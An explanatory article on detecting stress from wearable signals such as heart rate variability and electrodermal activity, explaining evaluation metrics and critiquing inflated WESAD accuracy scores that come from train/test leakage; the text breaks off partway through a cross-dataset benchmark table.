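# Detecting stress from wearable signals with deep neural networks: how well it works and what users need explained

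## Stress, the body signals a wearable records, and how a classifier is tested

Stress detection from wearables means estimating whether someone is under stress from signals recorded by a watch, wristband or chest strap. A program takes a short stretch of heart rate, skin conductance or similar data and classifies it as "stressed" or "not stressed". To build it, researchers collect recordings for which they know, or think they know, when people were under stress, and a machine-learning algorithm searches for a rule that separates those stretches from the rest. *Personalized Stress Detection Using Biosignals from Wearables* (Bolpagni, Pardini and colleagues, 2024) dates the first attempts with wearables to the early 2000s and reports a trend towards deep neural networks.

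### Acute and chronic stress

*An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* (Chatzaki and Tsiknakis, 2025) defines stress as the body's physiological and psychological response to a stressor, a real or perceived demand or threat that upsets the body's internal balance. Acute stress is short and follows an immediate stressor, while chronic stress comes from long exposure to stressors.

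The acute stress response has a fast part and a slow part. In the fast part, known as the "fight or flight" response, the brain stimulates the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, and the adrenal glands release adrenaline and noradrenaline. Heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate rise, and the sweat glands become active. At the same time, the parasympathetic nervous system, which slows the heart at rest, becomes less active. If the stressor persists, a slower chain of hormones triggers the release of cortisol. Wristbands record effects of the fast part, and none of the signals described below measures cortisol.

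Chronic stress differs from acute stress in more than duration. Nugroho, Rahmaniar and Ma'arif (2026) write in *A Narrative Review of AI Frameworks for Chronic Stress Detection* that repeated activation of the stress response causes wear and tear, which physiologists call allostatic load. Resting values shift, and the reaction to a new stressor may become exaggerated or blunted. Researchers disagree on what "chronic stress" means. *Chronic stress in relation to clinical burnout* sorts the published definitions into those that mean lasting exposure to stressors and those that mean lasting activation of the stress response. Someone who has nursed a sick parent for two years, and whose body has adapted, has chronic stress only under the first definition.

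This matters for any classifier trained on data from a short laboratory test, because such data contain only acute reactions. Some evidence suggests that the acute pattern weakens in chronically exhausted people, whom an employer or a doctor would presumably most want to find. In *Association Between Phasic Vagal‐Mediated Heart Rate Variability and Momentary Exhaustion*, moments of felt stress coincided with lower heart rate variability among participants with little chronic exhaustion, but not among the more exhausted.

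### What the sensors measure

Most of what a watch records about the heart comes from photoplethysmography (PPG). A small lamp shines into the skin and a photodetector measures how much light comes back. Blood absorbs light, so every pulse through the arteries dims the reflection a little. The resulting wave is the blood volume pulse (BVP), and counting its peaks gives the heart rate. The same sensor can also estimate blood oxygen (SpO2). PPG is very sensitive to movement. *Motion Artifact Reduction for Wrist-Worn Photoplethysmograph Sensors Based on Different Wavelengths* notes that the disturbance from a moving wrist can be much larger than the pulse and lie in the same frequency range, so a simple filter cannot separate the two.

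Heart rate rises slightly under stress. *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences in Neural Reactivity to Stress* used the Montreal Imaging Stress Task, in which participants do mental arithmetic and get failure feedback even for correct answers. Their average heart rate was 73 beats a minute in the stress condition and 68 in the control condition, a smaller increase than climbing a flight of stairs causes.

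Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between successive heartbeats. The measure most common in short recordings is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

RMSSD = √(mean of (next interval − this interval)²)

If three successive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 840 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 40 and −30, and the mean of their squares is 1,250. RMSSD is the square root of that mean, about 35 milliseconds. *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* (Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) explains that RMSSD mostly tracks the parasympathetic system, because that system can change the heart's timing from one beat to the next and the sympathetic system cannot. RMSSD falls when the parasympathetic system becomes less active. Five minutes of recording give a reliable value, and in a person at rest, one or two minutes, and sometimes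 30 seconds, come reasonably close. RMSSD measured at the wrist may agree only moderately with RMSSD from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity directly.

Stress has a small effect on RMSSD compared with the other things that change it. In *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task*, 56 people did a memory task with and without social stress, and their RMSSD was 3.5 milliseconds lower under stress. In the statistical model of the same data, the standard deviation between individuals was nearly 16 milliseconds, so a single low value is little evidence of stress unless one knows what is normal for that person. RMSSD also falls with physical activity. *Physiological stress reactivity and recovery* followed people through daily life and found that RMSSD was 5.8 milliseconds lower with each additional metabolic equivalent, a unit of energy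 use equal to the resting rate. Heart and lung disease, diabetes, alcohol, smoking, heat and breathing also affect HRV, according to *Assessing New Methods to Optimally Detect Episodes of Non-metabolic Heart Rate Variability*.

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the skin's electrical conductance, measured by electrodes on the wrist, fingers or palm. Sweat raises it, and only the sympathetic nervous system controls the sweat glands, so EDA is a more direct sign of sympathetic activation than any heart signal. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) gives typical figures. Average conductance is between 2 and 20 microsiemens. The signal combines a slow tonic level, which drifts over tens of seconds to minutes, with fast phasic responses, which rise within one to three seconds and lose half their height in another two to ten. Software separates the two by modelling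 the signal as the sum of a tonic part, a phasic part and noise. In the arithmetic experiment above, the skin conductance response roughly doubled under stress, from 0.39 to 0.81. The tonic level also varies with surroundings and from person to person, and a startling noise or a pleasant surprise can trigger a phasic response.

A small thermistor measures skin temperature, which falls under stress because blood vessels near the surface contract. A cold room has the same effect. An accelerometer records motion, which designers include so that a model can distinguish a heart racing from climbing stairs from one racing while the wearer sits at a desk. Motion itself is not a sign of stress, but if participants sit during the calm phase of an experiment and stand up to speak during the stressful phase, a model can score well by detecting posture.

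Sleep measures summarize a whole night. Devices use heart signals and movement to estimate when the wearer slept, and often in which stage. HRV is higher in non-REM sleep and lower in REM sleep, the stage of most vivid dreaming, so its nightly average depends on how much time the wearer spends in each. Stress disturbs sleep, but lost sleep can also change the signals used to detect stress. When experimenters restricted people's sleep, heart rate rose and HRV fell, and in one study that Ghazzal and colleagues cite, HRV took several nights to recover. A new parent's watch may therefore show a week of stress because the parent slept too little, even if they didn't feel stressed.

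All these signals register arousal, the activation of the body. Psychologists often place emotions on two axes, arousal and valence (pleasant or unpleasant). Excitement and fear are far apart in valence but close together in arousal, which is what the sensors pick up. In *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life*, Vaessen, Rintala and colleagues (2021) write that none of the usual measures is specific to stress, and they call this the method's Achilles' heel.

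### Where the labels come from

A classifier needs examples labeled with the right answer, and those labels have to come from outside the signal. Researchers have three main sources for them.

The simplest way to label the data is by the phase of an experiment. One example is the Trier Social Stress Test, which *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) calls the gold standard. A participant gets three minutes to prepare for a mock job interview, speaks for five minutes before a panel in white coats who give no sign of approval, and then spends five minutes on repeated subtraction, for example counting down from 2023 in steps of 17. The researcher labels the task "stressed" and a rest period "not stressed", which assumes that everyone reacted to the task. Cortisol rises two- to threefold in about 70 to 80 percent of participants, so by that measure the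 label is doubtful for the rest. *Virtual stress testing*, which used a virtual panel, found that heart rate and felt stress rose as expected, but only 11 of 24 participants showed a clear cortisol response.

Self-report is the second source. Participants fill in a questionnaire after each phase or, in daily life, answer short prompts several times a day about how they feel at that moment. The daily-life method is called ecological momentary assessment (EMA). Self-report is useful because only the person concerned can report a feeling, but people may misjudge their feelings or give an answer they think is acceptable. The questions also vary a lot. According to *A systematic scoping review identifying effective virtual reality stress tasks*, many researchers use scales for anxiety or mood and call the result subjective stress.

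The third is cortisol, and Vos, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable Machine Learning for Stress Monitoring from Wearable Devices*, describe the size of the cortisol response as the gold standard. But taking saliva samples interrupts what the person is doing, laboratory analysis takes time, and cortisol levels depend heavily on the time of day. For chronic stress, researchers can measure cortisol in hair, which grows about a centimetre a month and so preserves a rough record of past months.

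These sources often disagree. In the arithmetic experiment, participants rated the stress condition far more stressful than the control condition (26 against 15 on the study's scale), but their ratings correlated only weakly with heart rate (0.29) and skin conductance (0.19). Cortisol did not correlate with the ratings and was lower in the stress condition. Agreement was also weak outside the laboratory. Vaessen and colleagues collected 135 analyses of felt stress and heart or blood pressure measures in daily life, and 35 percent showed a link in the expected direction, even counting marginal results. Weber and colleagues' review of 104 daily-life studies, summarised in *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*, put the share at about half. In *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors*, average bodily arousal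 fell during the participants' stressful week, which the researchers had not expected.

A flawless detector of arousal would therefore still get many windows wrong when researchers score it against self-report. For the same reason, laboratory and daily-life scores are hard to compare. In Bolpagni and colleagues' table of studies, nearly all the daily-life studies take their labels from EMA, while the laboratory studies use the experimental condition or questionnaires about it. When a score drops from the laboratory to daily life, part of the drop may come from noisier signals and part from a change in what the model has to predict.

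### From signal to answer

The Empatica E4, a research wristband, records skin conductance, a measure of electrodermal activity (EDA), four times a second. It was used in 18 of the 23 public EDA datasets released since 2018. Researchers cut the recording into windows, so a 30-second window is a row of 120 numbers with one label. Windows ranged from 3.5 seconds to 5 minutes in the 22 EDA studies that Liu and Ning compared. A shorter window gives a result sooner but from less data.

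There are then two ways to classify each window. In the older approach, a person who knows the physiology chooses features to compute from it, such as the average level, the number of phasic responses, their height, and how quickly they rise. Liu and Ning compute 116 features, and the model receives only those. In the newer, end-to-end approach, the model receives the signal itself and learns which patterns to extract while it learns to classify. Learned features may capture something no physiologist thought of, but learning them takes a lot of data, and most of the 26 public datasets Liu and Ning list have fewer than 40 participants. One study in their survey compared the two approaches on the same recordings with the same classifier. Accuracy was 89.0 percent with features learned by a neural network and 95.1 percent with 20 ordinary statistics.

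Four kinds of model recur in this field.

A neural network consists of connected layers of simple units, and a "deep" network has many layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters, which are short patterns of weights, along the signal and computes how well the signal matches each filter at every position. Because each filter uses the same weights throughout, the network can detect a sudden rise in skin conductance whether it comes at second 3 or second 25.

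A recurrent network processes the window one time step at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. In a plain recurrent network, old information fades quickly from this summary. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates, which are learned controls on what the summary keeps and drops.

A random forest, unlike a neural network, consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the window contains more than four phasic responses, and is trained on a different random sample of the training data. The forest averages the trees' outputs or takes their majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual trees' errors.

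Whatever the model, its output is usually a number between 0 and 1, which researchers treat as the probability of stress. Numbers above a threshold, often 0.5, count as stress. A poorly chosen threshold can cause many errors. Liu and Ning trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. The model ranked the windows quite well, giving a stressed window a higher number than a calm one about 83 percent of the time. But nearly all the numbers were above the threshold, so it correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the stressed windows and only 3.4 percent of the calm ones. A different threshold might have corrected much of this, but it is hard to choose one in advance for people without labelled data. Vos and colleagues found no method of setting thresholds that worked across models.

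### Scores

Accuracy is the share of windows that the model labels correctly. It can easily mislead in this field because stress is usually the rarer state. If 20 of 100 windows are stressed, a model that always outputs "calm" is 80 percent accurate but never detects stress.

Other scores expose it. Sensitivity is the share of stressed windows that the model labels "stressed", and specificity is the share of calm windows that it labels "calm". F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of "stressed" answers that are correct. With TP for correct "stressed" answers, FP for false alarms, FN for missed stress and TN for correct "calm" answers, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

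MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1. A model that predicts the same class every time scores 0 by convention, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero.

| Score on 100 windows, 20 of them stressed | Always "calm" | Always "stressed" | Finds 15 of the 20, with 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 20% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 100% | 75% |
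| Specificity | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| MCC | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

The model in the last column clearly has some value, but its accuracy is only five points higher than the useless model's. F1 can also mislead when stress is the more common class. In MAUS, a public dataset recorded during a memory task, 880 of 1,320 windows are labeled "stressed". A model that always answers "stressed" would get an F1 of 0.80 on this dataset but an MCC of 0. Liu and Ning report MCC throughout for this reason.

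### Testing on people the model has not met

A classifier's score is hard to interpret unless we know whose windows it was tested on. Shuffling all the windows, then training on most and testing on the rest, gives a misleading score because two windows recorded a minute apart from the same person are near copies. *Take it Personally* (2026) warns that a random split can easily put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Overlapping windows make this worse. Some researchers move a 60-second window forward by a quarter of a second at a time, so neighbouring windows share all but a quarter-second of their data.

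This is a case of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates the score. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites this count in discussing the same fault in gesture recognition. The size of the inflation depends on the data. Liu and Ning report that accuracy on one emotion-recognition dataset differed by 21.6 percentage points between testing on people in the training data and testing on new people, with the data, features and classifier held constant.

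The standard remedy is leave-one-subject-out testing (LOSO). The researcher trains the model on all participants but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each participant has been left out once. The score is the average over all rounds. *Deep Discriminative Feature Fusion of Convolutional and Attention-Based Recurrent Representations* (2026) recommends LOSO for stress monitoring because a real product must also work for new users without retraining. However, the average can hide very poor results for individual participants. *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough* (2026) describes one participant in WESAD, a widely used laboratory dataset, with 21 stressed windows. A safety check withheld the answer for three of them, and the model labelled the other 18 wrongly.

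LOSO does not rule out other kinds of leakage. If a researcher uses the whole dataset to choose features or settings before leaving anyone out, the test person's data has already influenced the model. Liu and Ning count four studies with leakage out of 22, although they describe five. One of these reported 100 percent accuracy after fitting a step that used the labels of all measurements, including the test data. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example from medicine, in which a Parkinson's model's score rose from 0.71 without leakage to almost perfect when its inputs were selected using the whole cohort's diagnoses.

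LOSO tests how well a model does on a new person from whom it has no data. Often a little data is available, and the researcher can then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a few labelled windows from the person or setting where it will be used. In one study in Liu and Ning's survey, fine-tuning on 40 windows from the new user raised accuracy on WESAD by 3.4 percentage points. The researcher then has to keep that person's training and test windows well apart. *Take it Personally* splits each participant's recordings by whole days, training the model on earlier days and testing it on later ones.

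## A convolutional network that scored 99.8 percent on laboratory recordings

Li and Liu (2020), in *Stress detection using deep neural networks*, reported a convolutional network that separated stressed from calm windows with 99.80 percent accuracy. The best older method had reached about 93 percent on the same recordings. The network is now outdated, but researchers still publish scores of 98 or 99 percent on these recordings, so it still matters how such scores arise.

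### The WESAD recordings

Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues made the recordings public in *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (2018), and WESAD has since become the field's default dataset. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a 2026 review of stress measurement in college students, counted 67 studies that used WESAD, about 80 percent of those that relied on an existing dataset. A stress report modelled on a blood test also builds on WESAD.

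Seventeen graduate students at a Bosch research centre in Germany took part, but sensors failed for two of them, which left twelve men and three women with an average age of 27.5. Schmidt and colleagues excluded heavy smokers, pregnant women and anyone with a mental disorder or a chronic or cardiovascular disease.

Each participant wore two devices. A chest strap recorded ECG, EDA, muscle activity, breathing, skin temperature and three-axis acceleration 700 times a second. An Empatica E4 on the wrist recorded blood volume pulse 64 times a second, acceleration 32 times a second, and EDA and skin temperature four times a second.

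A session took about two hours. It began with a 20-minute baseline, during which the participant had magazines to read. Participants then watched eleven funny video clips, 392 seconds in all, and took a version of the Trier Social Stress Test, in an order that varied between participants. The stress test took about ten minutes and had its usual two parts, a speech and a countdown. Participants spoke without notes about their own strengths and weaknesses, and had to restart the countdown after every mistake. Schmidt and colleagues told them that the three panel members were human resources specialists from the research centre and that a good impression could help their careers. Participants learned only at the end of the session that the panel members were ordinary researchers.

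The session also included guided meditation, which most classification studies leave out. The other three phases last about 36 minutes per person in total, of which 53 percent is baseline, 30 percent stress and 17 percent amusement. A model that always predicts "not stressed" is therefore correct about 70 percent of the time.

The labels come from the phases of the experiment. Questionnaires suggest that the stress label is reasonable for this group. Average anxiety scores rose from 10.8 after the baseline to 18.5 after the stress test, and self-rated arousal rose from 2.5 to 6.8. After the videos, arousal was only 3.0. The three-class task (baseline, stress or amusement) is much harder than the binary one because body signals during amusement look a lot like those at baseline.

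### One window's path through the network

Li and Liu cut the chest signals into five-second windows. At 700 samples a second, each window holds 3,500 numbers per channel. There are eight channels, counting each direction of acceleration separately, so the network receives 28,000 numbers per window and no features chosen by a person.

Each channel first goes through its own block of convolution and pooling layers. At every position along the signal, a convolution layer computes

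z = w·a + b

where a is a short stretch of signal, w is the filter's weights and b is a constant called the bias. The layer then replaces negative results with zero. Take a filter (−1, 0, 1) with a bias of −1, and the signal 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8. The first position gives −2 + 0 + 3 − 1 = 0. The next two positions give 4 each and the last gives 0, so the output is 0, 4, 4, 0. If the signal falls instead (8, 8, 7, 3, 2, 2), the output is all zeros. This filter detects rises. In the real network nobody picks the weights, because training sets them.

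Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each group of neighbouring values. With groups of two, the series 0, 4, 4, 0 becomes 4, 4. This shortens the series and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

Readers can check the published dimensions by hand. A filter or pooling window of k samples that moves s samples at a time turns a series of length n into one of length (n − k)/s + 1, with the fraction rounded down.

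| Step in one block | Setting | Number of series | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one channel | 1 | 3,500 |
| First convolution | 8 filters of 15 samples, step 2 | 8 | 1,743 |
| First pooling | groups of 4 | 8 | 435 |
| Second convolution | 16 filters of 7, step 2 | 16 | 215 |
| Second pooling | groups of 4 | 16 | 53 |
| Third convolution | 32 filters of 3, step 1 | 32 | 51 |
| Third pooling, as published | groups of 2 | 32 | 25 |
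| Third pooling, alternative | groups of 3 | 32 | 17 |

Li and Liu state that each block puts out 32 series of length 17, but their text and table both give the last pooling size as 2, which would produce a length of 25. A pooling size of 3 would produce 17, so one of the two published numbers is probably wrong. Padding the ends of the signal with zeros doesn't resolve the mismatch, because it gives a length of 27 or 18. The first filter also seems to be 32 samples long in the table and 15 in the text, though either value gives a length of 51 before the last pooling. These mismatches don't affect the argument about the scores, but anyone rebuilding the network has to guess which values are right.

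With length 17, the eight blocks produce 8 × 32 × 17 = 4,352 numbers. These go into a dense layer, in which every unit receives every input. That layer has 32 units, the next has 16, and the last has one. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the last unit's result, z, into a number between 0 and 1. If z is 2, the output is 0.88 and the window counts as stressed. For the three-class task, the last layer has three units, and their outputs add up to 1.

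The wrist signals have far fewer samples, so Li and Liu processed them with a simpler network that has no filters. The pulse goes through two dense layers and acceleration through one. The network then combines the results with the EDA and temperature values and passes them all through three more dense layers.

The chest network is large for its data. It has about 160,000 weights if each block has its own, while 15 people with 36 minutes each yield about 6,500 windows without overlap. The windows are also short. Five seconds contain perhaps five to eight heartbeats, too few for a reliable measure of heart rate variability, and a single phasic EDA response can take longer than five seconds to rise and half fade. A five-second window does capture levels well, such as how warm and sweaty the skin is and how the body is tilted.

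### The scores and the test behind them

Li and Liu compared their accuracies with the best that Schmidt and colleagues had obtained using older methods, such as random forests and linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with a weighted sum of features.

| Task and sensor | Li and Liu, all signals | Schmidt and colleagues, all signals | Li and Liu, no accelerometer | Schmidt and colleagues, no accelerometer |
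|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, chest | 99.80% | 92.83% | 99.14% | 93.12% |
| Binary, wrist | 99.65% | 87.12% | 97.62% | 88.33% |
| Three-class, chest | 99.55% | 76.50% | 97.48% | 80.34% |
| Three-class, wrist | 98.38% | 75.21% | 93.64% | 76.17% |

The two groups tested their models differently, although Li and Liu call this an "apples-to-apples comparison" because both used the same dataset. Schmidt and colleagues evaluated all their models with leave-one-subject-out testing (LOSO), so every score in their columns comes from people whose data the model was not trained on. Li and Liu shuffled all the windows, trained on 70 percent and tested on the other 30 percent, so every participant almost certainly had windows in both sets.

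In a split like this, nearly every test window has a close neighbour in the training data. Both adjacent windows land in the test set only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so about 91 percent of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. If we count two windows on each side, the figure is over 99 percent. Li and Liu also list tenfold cross-validation, which repeats a test on ten different portions of the data, but they don't mention dividing the data by person there either.

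Neighbouring windows matter so much because signal levels change slowly. Suppose someone's skin is at 33.2 degrees during the speech and 33.6 during the baseline. A network that has seen other windows from the same speech can learn that 33.2, together with this person's typical skin conductance, means "stressed". That rule is useless for a new person whose skin is at 33.2 degrees while they read a magazine. Li and Liu fed the signals directly into the network and describe no step for removing each person's own level.

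So we cannot tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the network and how much from the easier test. Li and Liu write that 15 participants may not represent the population and that the networks need larger and more diverse datasets. But more participants would not have fixed the problem with the test as long as the researchers kept shuffling everyone's windows together.

### Motion and speech

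Without accelerometer data, the networks' three-class accuracy at the wrist fell from 98.38 to 93.64 percent, so errors rose almost fourfold. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests on new people, by contrast, the best accuracy was 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points higher without the accelerometer. Li and Liu take this difference as a sign that their networks make better use of the additional data.

Posture may be a simpler explanation. Schmidt and colleagues deliberately had about half the participants stand and the others sit in each of the three phases. An accelerometer measures gravity, so it also detects the tilt of the chest or wrist. If one participant sat during the baseline and stood for the speech, tilt separates that person's calm windows from the stressed ones, and a network trained on both phases can learn this. Another participant may have done the opposite. Tilt would then help the network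 in a shuffled test and mislead it in a test on new people, which is the pattern in the table.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested models that used only motion data. On new people, the best of these was 73.87 percent accurate on the binary task, not much better than the 69.94 percent for always answering "not stressed". They concluded that their classifiers had not merely learned motion patterns. That conclusion does not extend to the 2020 networks, because Li and Liu reported no motion-only score. Leaving out the accelerometer does not fix Li and Liu's test either. The 93.64 percent score without it is still 17 points above the corresponding result on new people, and skin temperature or EDA can reveal the person and the phase just as tilt can.

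LOSO cannot remove a confounder that all participants share, such as speech. Everyone talked during the stress test, and nobody had to talk during the baseline or the videos. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests, breathing was the strongest single chest signal, scoring 88.09 percent on the binary task by itself. When they trained a decision tree on all the signals, the most important feature was the variation in how long people breathed out. They acknowledge that their classifiers may partly have learned to distinguish speaking from silence. Even the 93 percent on new people may therefore be too optimistic for daily life, where such a detector could easily mistake a cheerful phone call for stress.

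### Later scores near 99 percent

Some more recent papers have the same weakness, sometimes in a different form. Almadhor, Ojo and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for emotion and stress detection*, reached 98 percent on WESAD's three-class task. They pooled all participants' data, dropped the column that identified the person, and split the 135,650 rows into 70 percent for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. They kept the class proportions equal but do not describe separating the data by person. Li and Liu did essentially the same, but this split may leak even more information between the training and test sets. Schmidt and colleagues obtained a similar number of windows, about 133,000, by starting a new 60-second window every quarter of a second. If these rows were produced the same way, neighbouring rows are almost identical.

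Calvo, Martin and Martin (2025), in *Early Detection of Chronic Stress Using Wearable Devices*, reached 99.8 percent on the binary task, although WESAD contains only acute stress, as they note. They split the data without shuffling it, using the first 70 percent for training, the next 15 percent for choosing settings and the last 15 percent for testing. This is better than a random split, but the same 15 people are in all three parts.

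The windows also overlap heavily. Each lasted four minutes and began one second after the previous one, and Calvo and colleagues cut them before splitting the data for training and testing. A ten-minute stress test gives about 360 windows, and if they split each phase separately, even the last test window shares more than two minutes of signal with the last training window. Leaving out the amusement phase made the task even easier. A random forest scored 99.6 percent in the same evaluation, so deep learning contributed little to the result.

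Neither of these scores should be ranked alongside LOSO results. Stržinar, Sanchis and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Stress Detection Using Frequency Spectrum Analysis of Wrist-Measured Electrodermal Activity* when they compared seven earlier approaches on WESAD. One had an accuracy of 95 to 97 percent, but its developers had not used LOSO and had apparently ignored the amusement data. Almadhor and colleagues summarise a WESAD study that ran both kinds of test. Its best F1 was 99 percent on people whose data the models had been trained on, and 93 percent on new people.

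On the binary task, accuracy can be only slightly lower on new people than on people in the training data. In *An interpretable multimodal deep learning model for physiological stress detection*, Tibermacine, Tibermacine and colleagues (2026) combined ECG, EDA and breathing from the chest strap in 20-second windows. Their network was 97.2 percent accurate on people it had trained on and 94.8 percent on new people. The accuracy on new people is the figure to compare with the 93.12 percent that a linear method reached in 2018, and it is less than two points higher. Stress in WESAD seems to be fairly easy to recognise in a new person, at least with a chest strap and with everyone talking.

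Amusement is where models fail on new people. Schmidt and colleagues' best three-class model found about 88 percent of the stressed windows but only 35 percent of the amused ones, and it labelled most of the others "baseline". (These shares treat the rows of their published table as the true classes, although the heading has it the other way round, because only the row totals match the 53, 30 and 17 percent.)

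Leonelli, Jodra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Classification of Physiological Activation States Through Biosignal Analysis*, grouped the phases differently, counting stress and amusement together as "activation" and trying to separate them from baseline and meditation. Using ECG and breathing, they reached 82.5 percent on new people. They rescaled each person's features by that person's average and spread, which a product could do only after a calibration period.

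### A network for each person

If levels differ so much between people, one could train a separate network for each person. Li and Washington (2024) tried this on WESAD's three-class task in *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition*. They trained the same kind of network in three ways and tested every version on the last 15 percent of each phase from one participant.

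| Training data (first 70 percent of each phase) | Mean accuracy | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| That participant only | 95.06% | 0.917 |
| All participants, including that one | 66.95% | 0.425 |
| All participants except that one | 67.65% | 0.431 |

The general networks performed poorly, which weakens the case that the 27-point lead makes for personal networks. For six participants, the network trained on everyone else was 52 to 54 percent accurate, which matches the share of baseline windows, and its F1 was close to the 0.23 it would get by always answering "baseline". For three others, it was 82 or 83 percent accurate with an F1 of about 0.62, the scores a network would get by labeling every baseline and stress window correctly and mistaking all amusement for baseline.

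Li and Washington say they used the same settings for all the networks and did not tune the general ones. Schmidt and colleagues reached 80.34 percent on new people, which is a fairer benchmark and cuts the lead to about 15 points. Adding the test participant's own data to the general network made no difference, which is also strange. If those data are as valuable as the first row suggests, they should have helped at least a little, unless the general network was badly fitted.

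The test of the personal networks was also easy. Training and test windows were no longer interleaved, an improvement over 2020. But each participant went through only one stress test, so the test windows came from the last minute and a half of the same ten minutes that had supplied the training data. Each window had just 64 samples, or 0.09 seconds, which is much shorter than a heartbeat and too short to measure heart rate, so the networks presumably relied on levels again. The 95 percent therefore shows that a network can recognise the rest of a phase it has mostly seen already, but not whether it would recognise the same person's stress on another day. The networks scored 100.00 percent for five participants but only 68.36 percent for participant 1, and Li and Washington could not determine why.

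A more realistic version starts with a general network and adapts it. Peng and Guo (2026) did this in *ECG-Based Emotion Recognition Using Beat-Level Complementary Feature Fusion*, using five-second windows, as Li and Liu did, but with ECG as the only signal. On new people, their network's three-class accuracy was 52.81 percent, slightly below the 52.88 percent that always answering "baseline" would have given. Six other networks they tested had a similar or lower F1. Schmidt and colleagues reached 66.29 percent on new people from ECG alone with a linear method and 60-second windows, so five seconds may be too short.

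Peng and Guo then fine-tuned the network on the first 40 seconds of each phase from the new person and tested it on the part after 45 seconds. Accuracy rose to 78.69 percent. A fresh network trained on the same 40 seconds per phase had an average F1 about 30 points lower than the fine-tuned one, so recordings from other people are useful as long as the network also gets some data from the user.

Collecting the calibration data would be awkward, because a new user would have to undergo something like a mock job interview so that the device could record 40 seconds of labelled stress. Testing also began only five seconds after the calibration data ended, within the same phase of the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the calibration would still work the next morning. The participants were the same few Bosch students as in all the other studies here, which is one reason to look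 at results from other datasets, such as those in a 2026 benchmark that covers five of them.

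## The same task tested across five datasets

In a September 2026 benchmark, Liu and Ning trained the same models on five public datasets to classify 30-second windows as stressed or calm from electrodermal activity (EDA) alone. The datasets contain 9,751 windows from 95 people. Within each dataset, Liu and Ning scored the models with leave-one-subject-out testing (LOSO). They had first reviewed 22 earlier EDA studies and concluded that the published scores were not comparable.

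### What the audit of 22 studies found

On WESAD, the accuracies in these studies range from 65.9 percent for three classes to 98.6 percent for two. The number of classes explains some of the spread, but two studies that did the binary task with LOSO reported 97.03 and 84.87 percent. They differed in features, classifier, window length, overlap and normalisation, so the 12-point gap could come from any of these.

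Filtering varies just as much. Eight studies give the cutoff of a low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations, and one used a band-pass filter. Six describe their filtering incompletely or did something else, and seven report no separate filter. Only eight used windows of 30 or 60 seconds. The step between windows can also affect results. In one study on WESAD, the F1 of every classifier rose by more than 11 points when the researchers moved the window by 30 seconds at a time instead of a quarter of a second.

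Seven of the 22 studies trained and tested on the same people. All seven date from 2022 or earlier, so this mistake seems to have disappeared from studies that use only EDA, but other leaks remain. Three studies, including the one that reported 97.03 percent, selected their features on the same data they used to report performance. More recently, *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* (Birkenmaier, Kanuganti and Stork, 2026) combined 20 ordinary statistics with 32 features learned by a neural network and reached 98.62 percent on chest EDA from 14 WESAD participants. Birkenmaier and colleagues used LOSO, but according to Liu and Ning they had already fitted the feature scaler and searched for the best settings on the complete dataset. Nobody knows how much this raised the score, which the paper presents as 1.62 points better than a benchmark of 97.0 percent for PyEDA, a software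 toolbox for EDA analysis.

The 22 studies used only nine of the 26 public datasets that Liu and Ning found. This is a serious gap because results can differ widely between datasets. One group ran the same method on two datasets and got 66.3 percent on one and 92.9 percent on the other.

### The datasets and the signal

The five datasets in the benchmark cover different kinds of stress. In MAUS, people do a memory task. In AffectiveROAD, they drive through real traffic around Tunis. EmpaticaE4Stress simulates office work with Lego assembly, mental arithmetic and a short self-presentation, and Neuro mixes physical, cognitive and emotional stressors.

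The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for a random forest and a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that reads each window forwards and backwards. The last two columns give the best result from training on a single other dataset.

| Dataset | People | Windows | Stressed | Forest, same dataset | BiLSTM, same dataset | Forest, best other dataset | BiLSTM, best other dataset |
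|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 15 | 1,473 | 22% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| AffectiveROAD | 9 | 3,317 | 55% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Neuro | 20 | 1,491 | 47% | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| EmpaticaE4Stress | 29 | 2,150 | 65% | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
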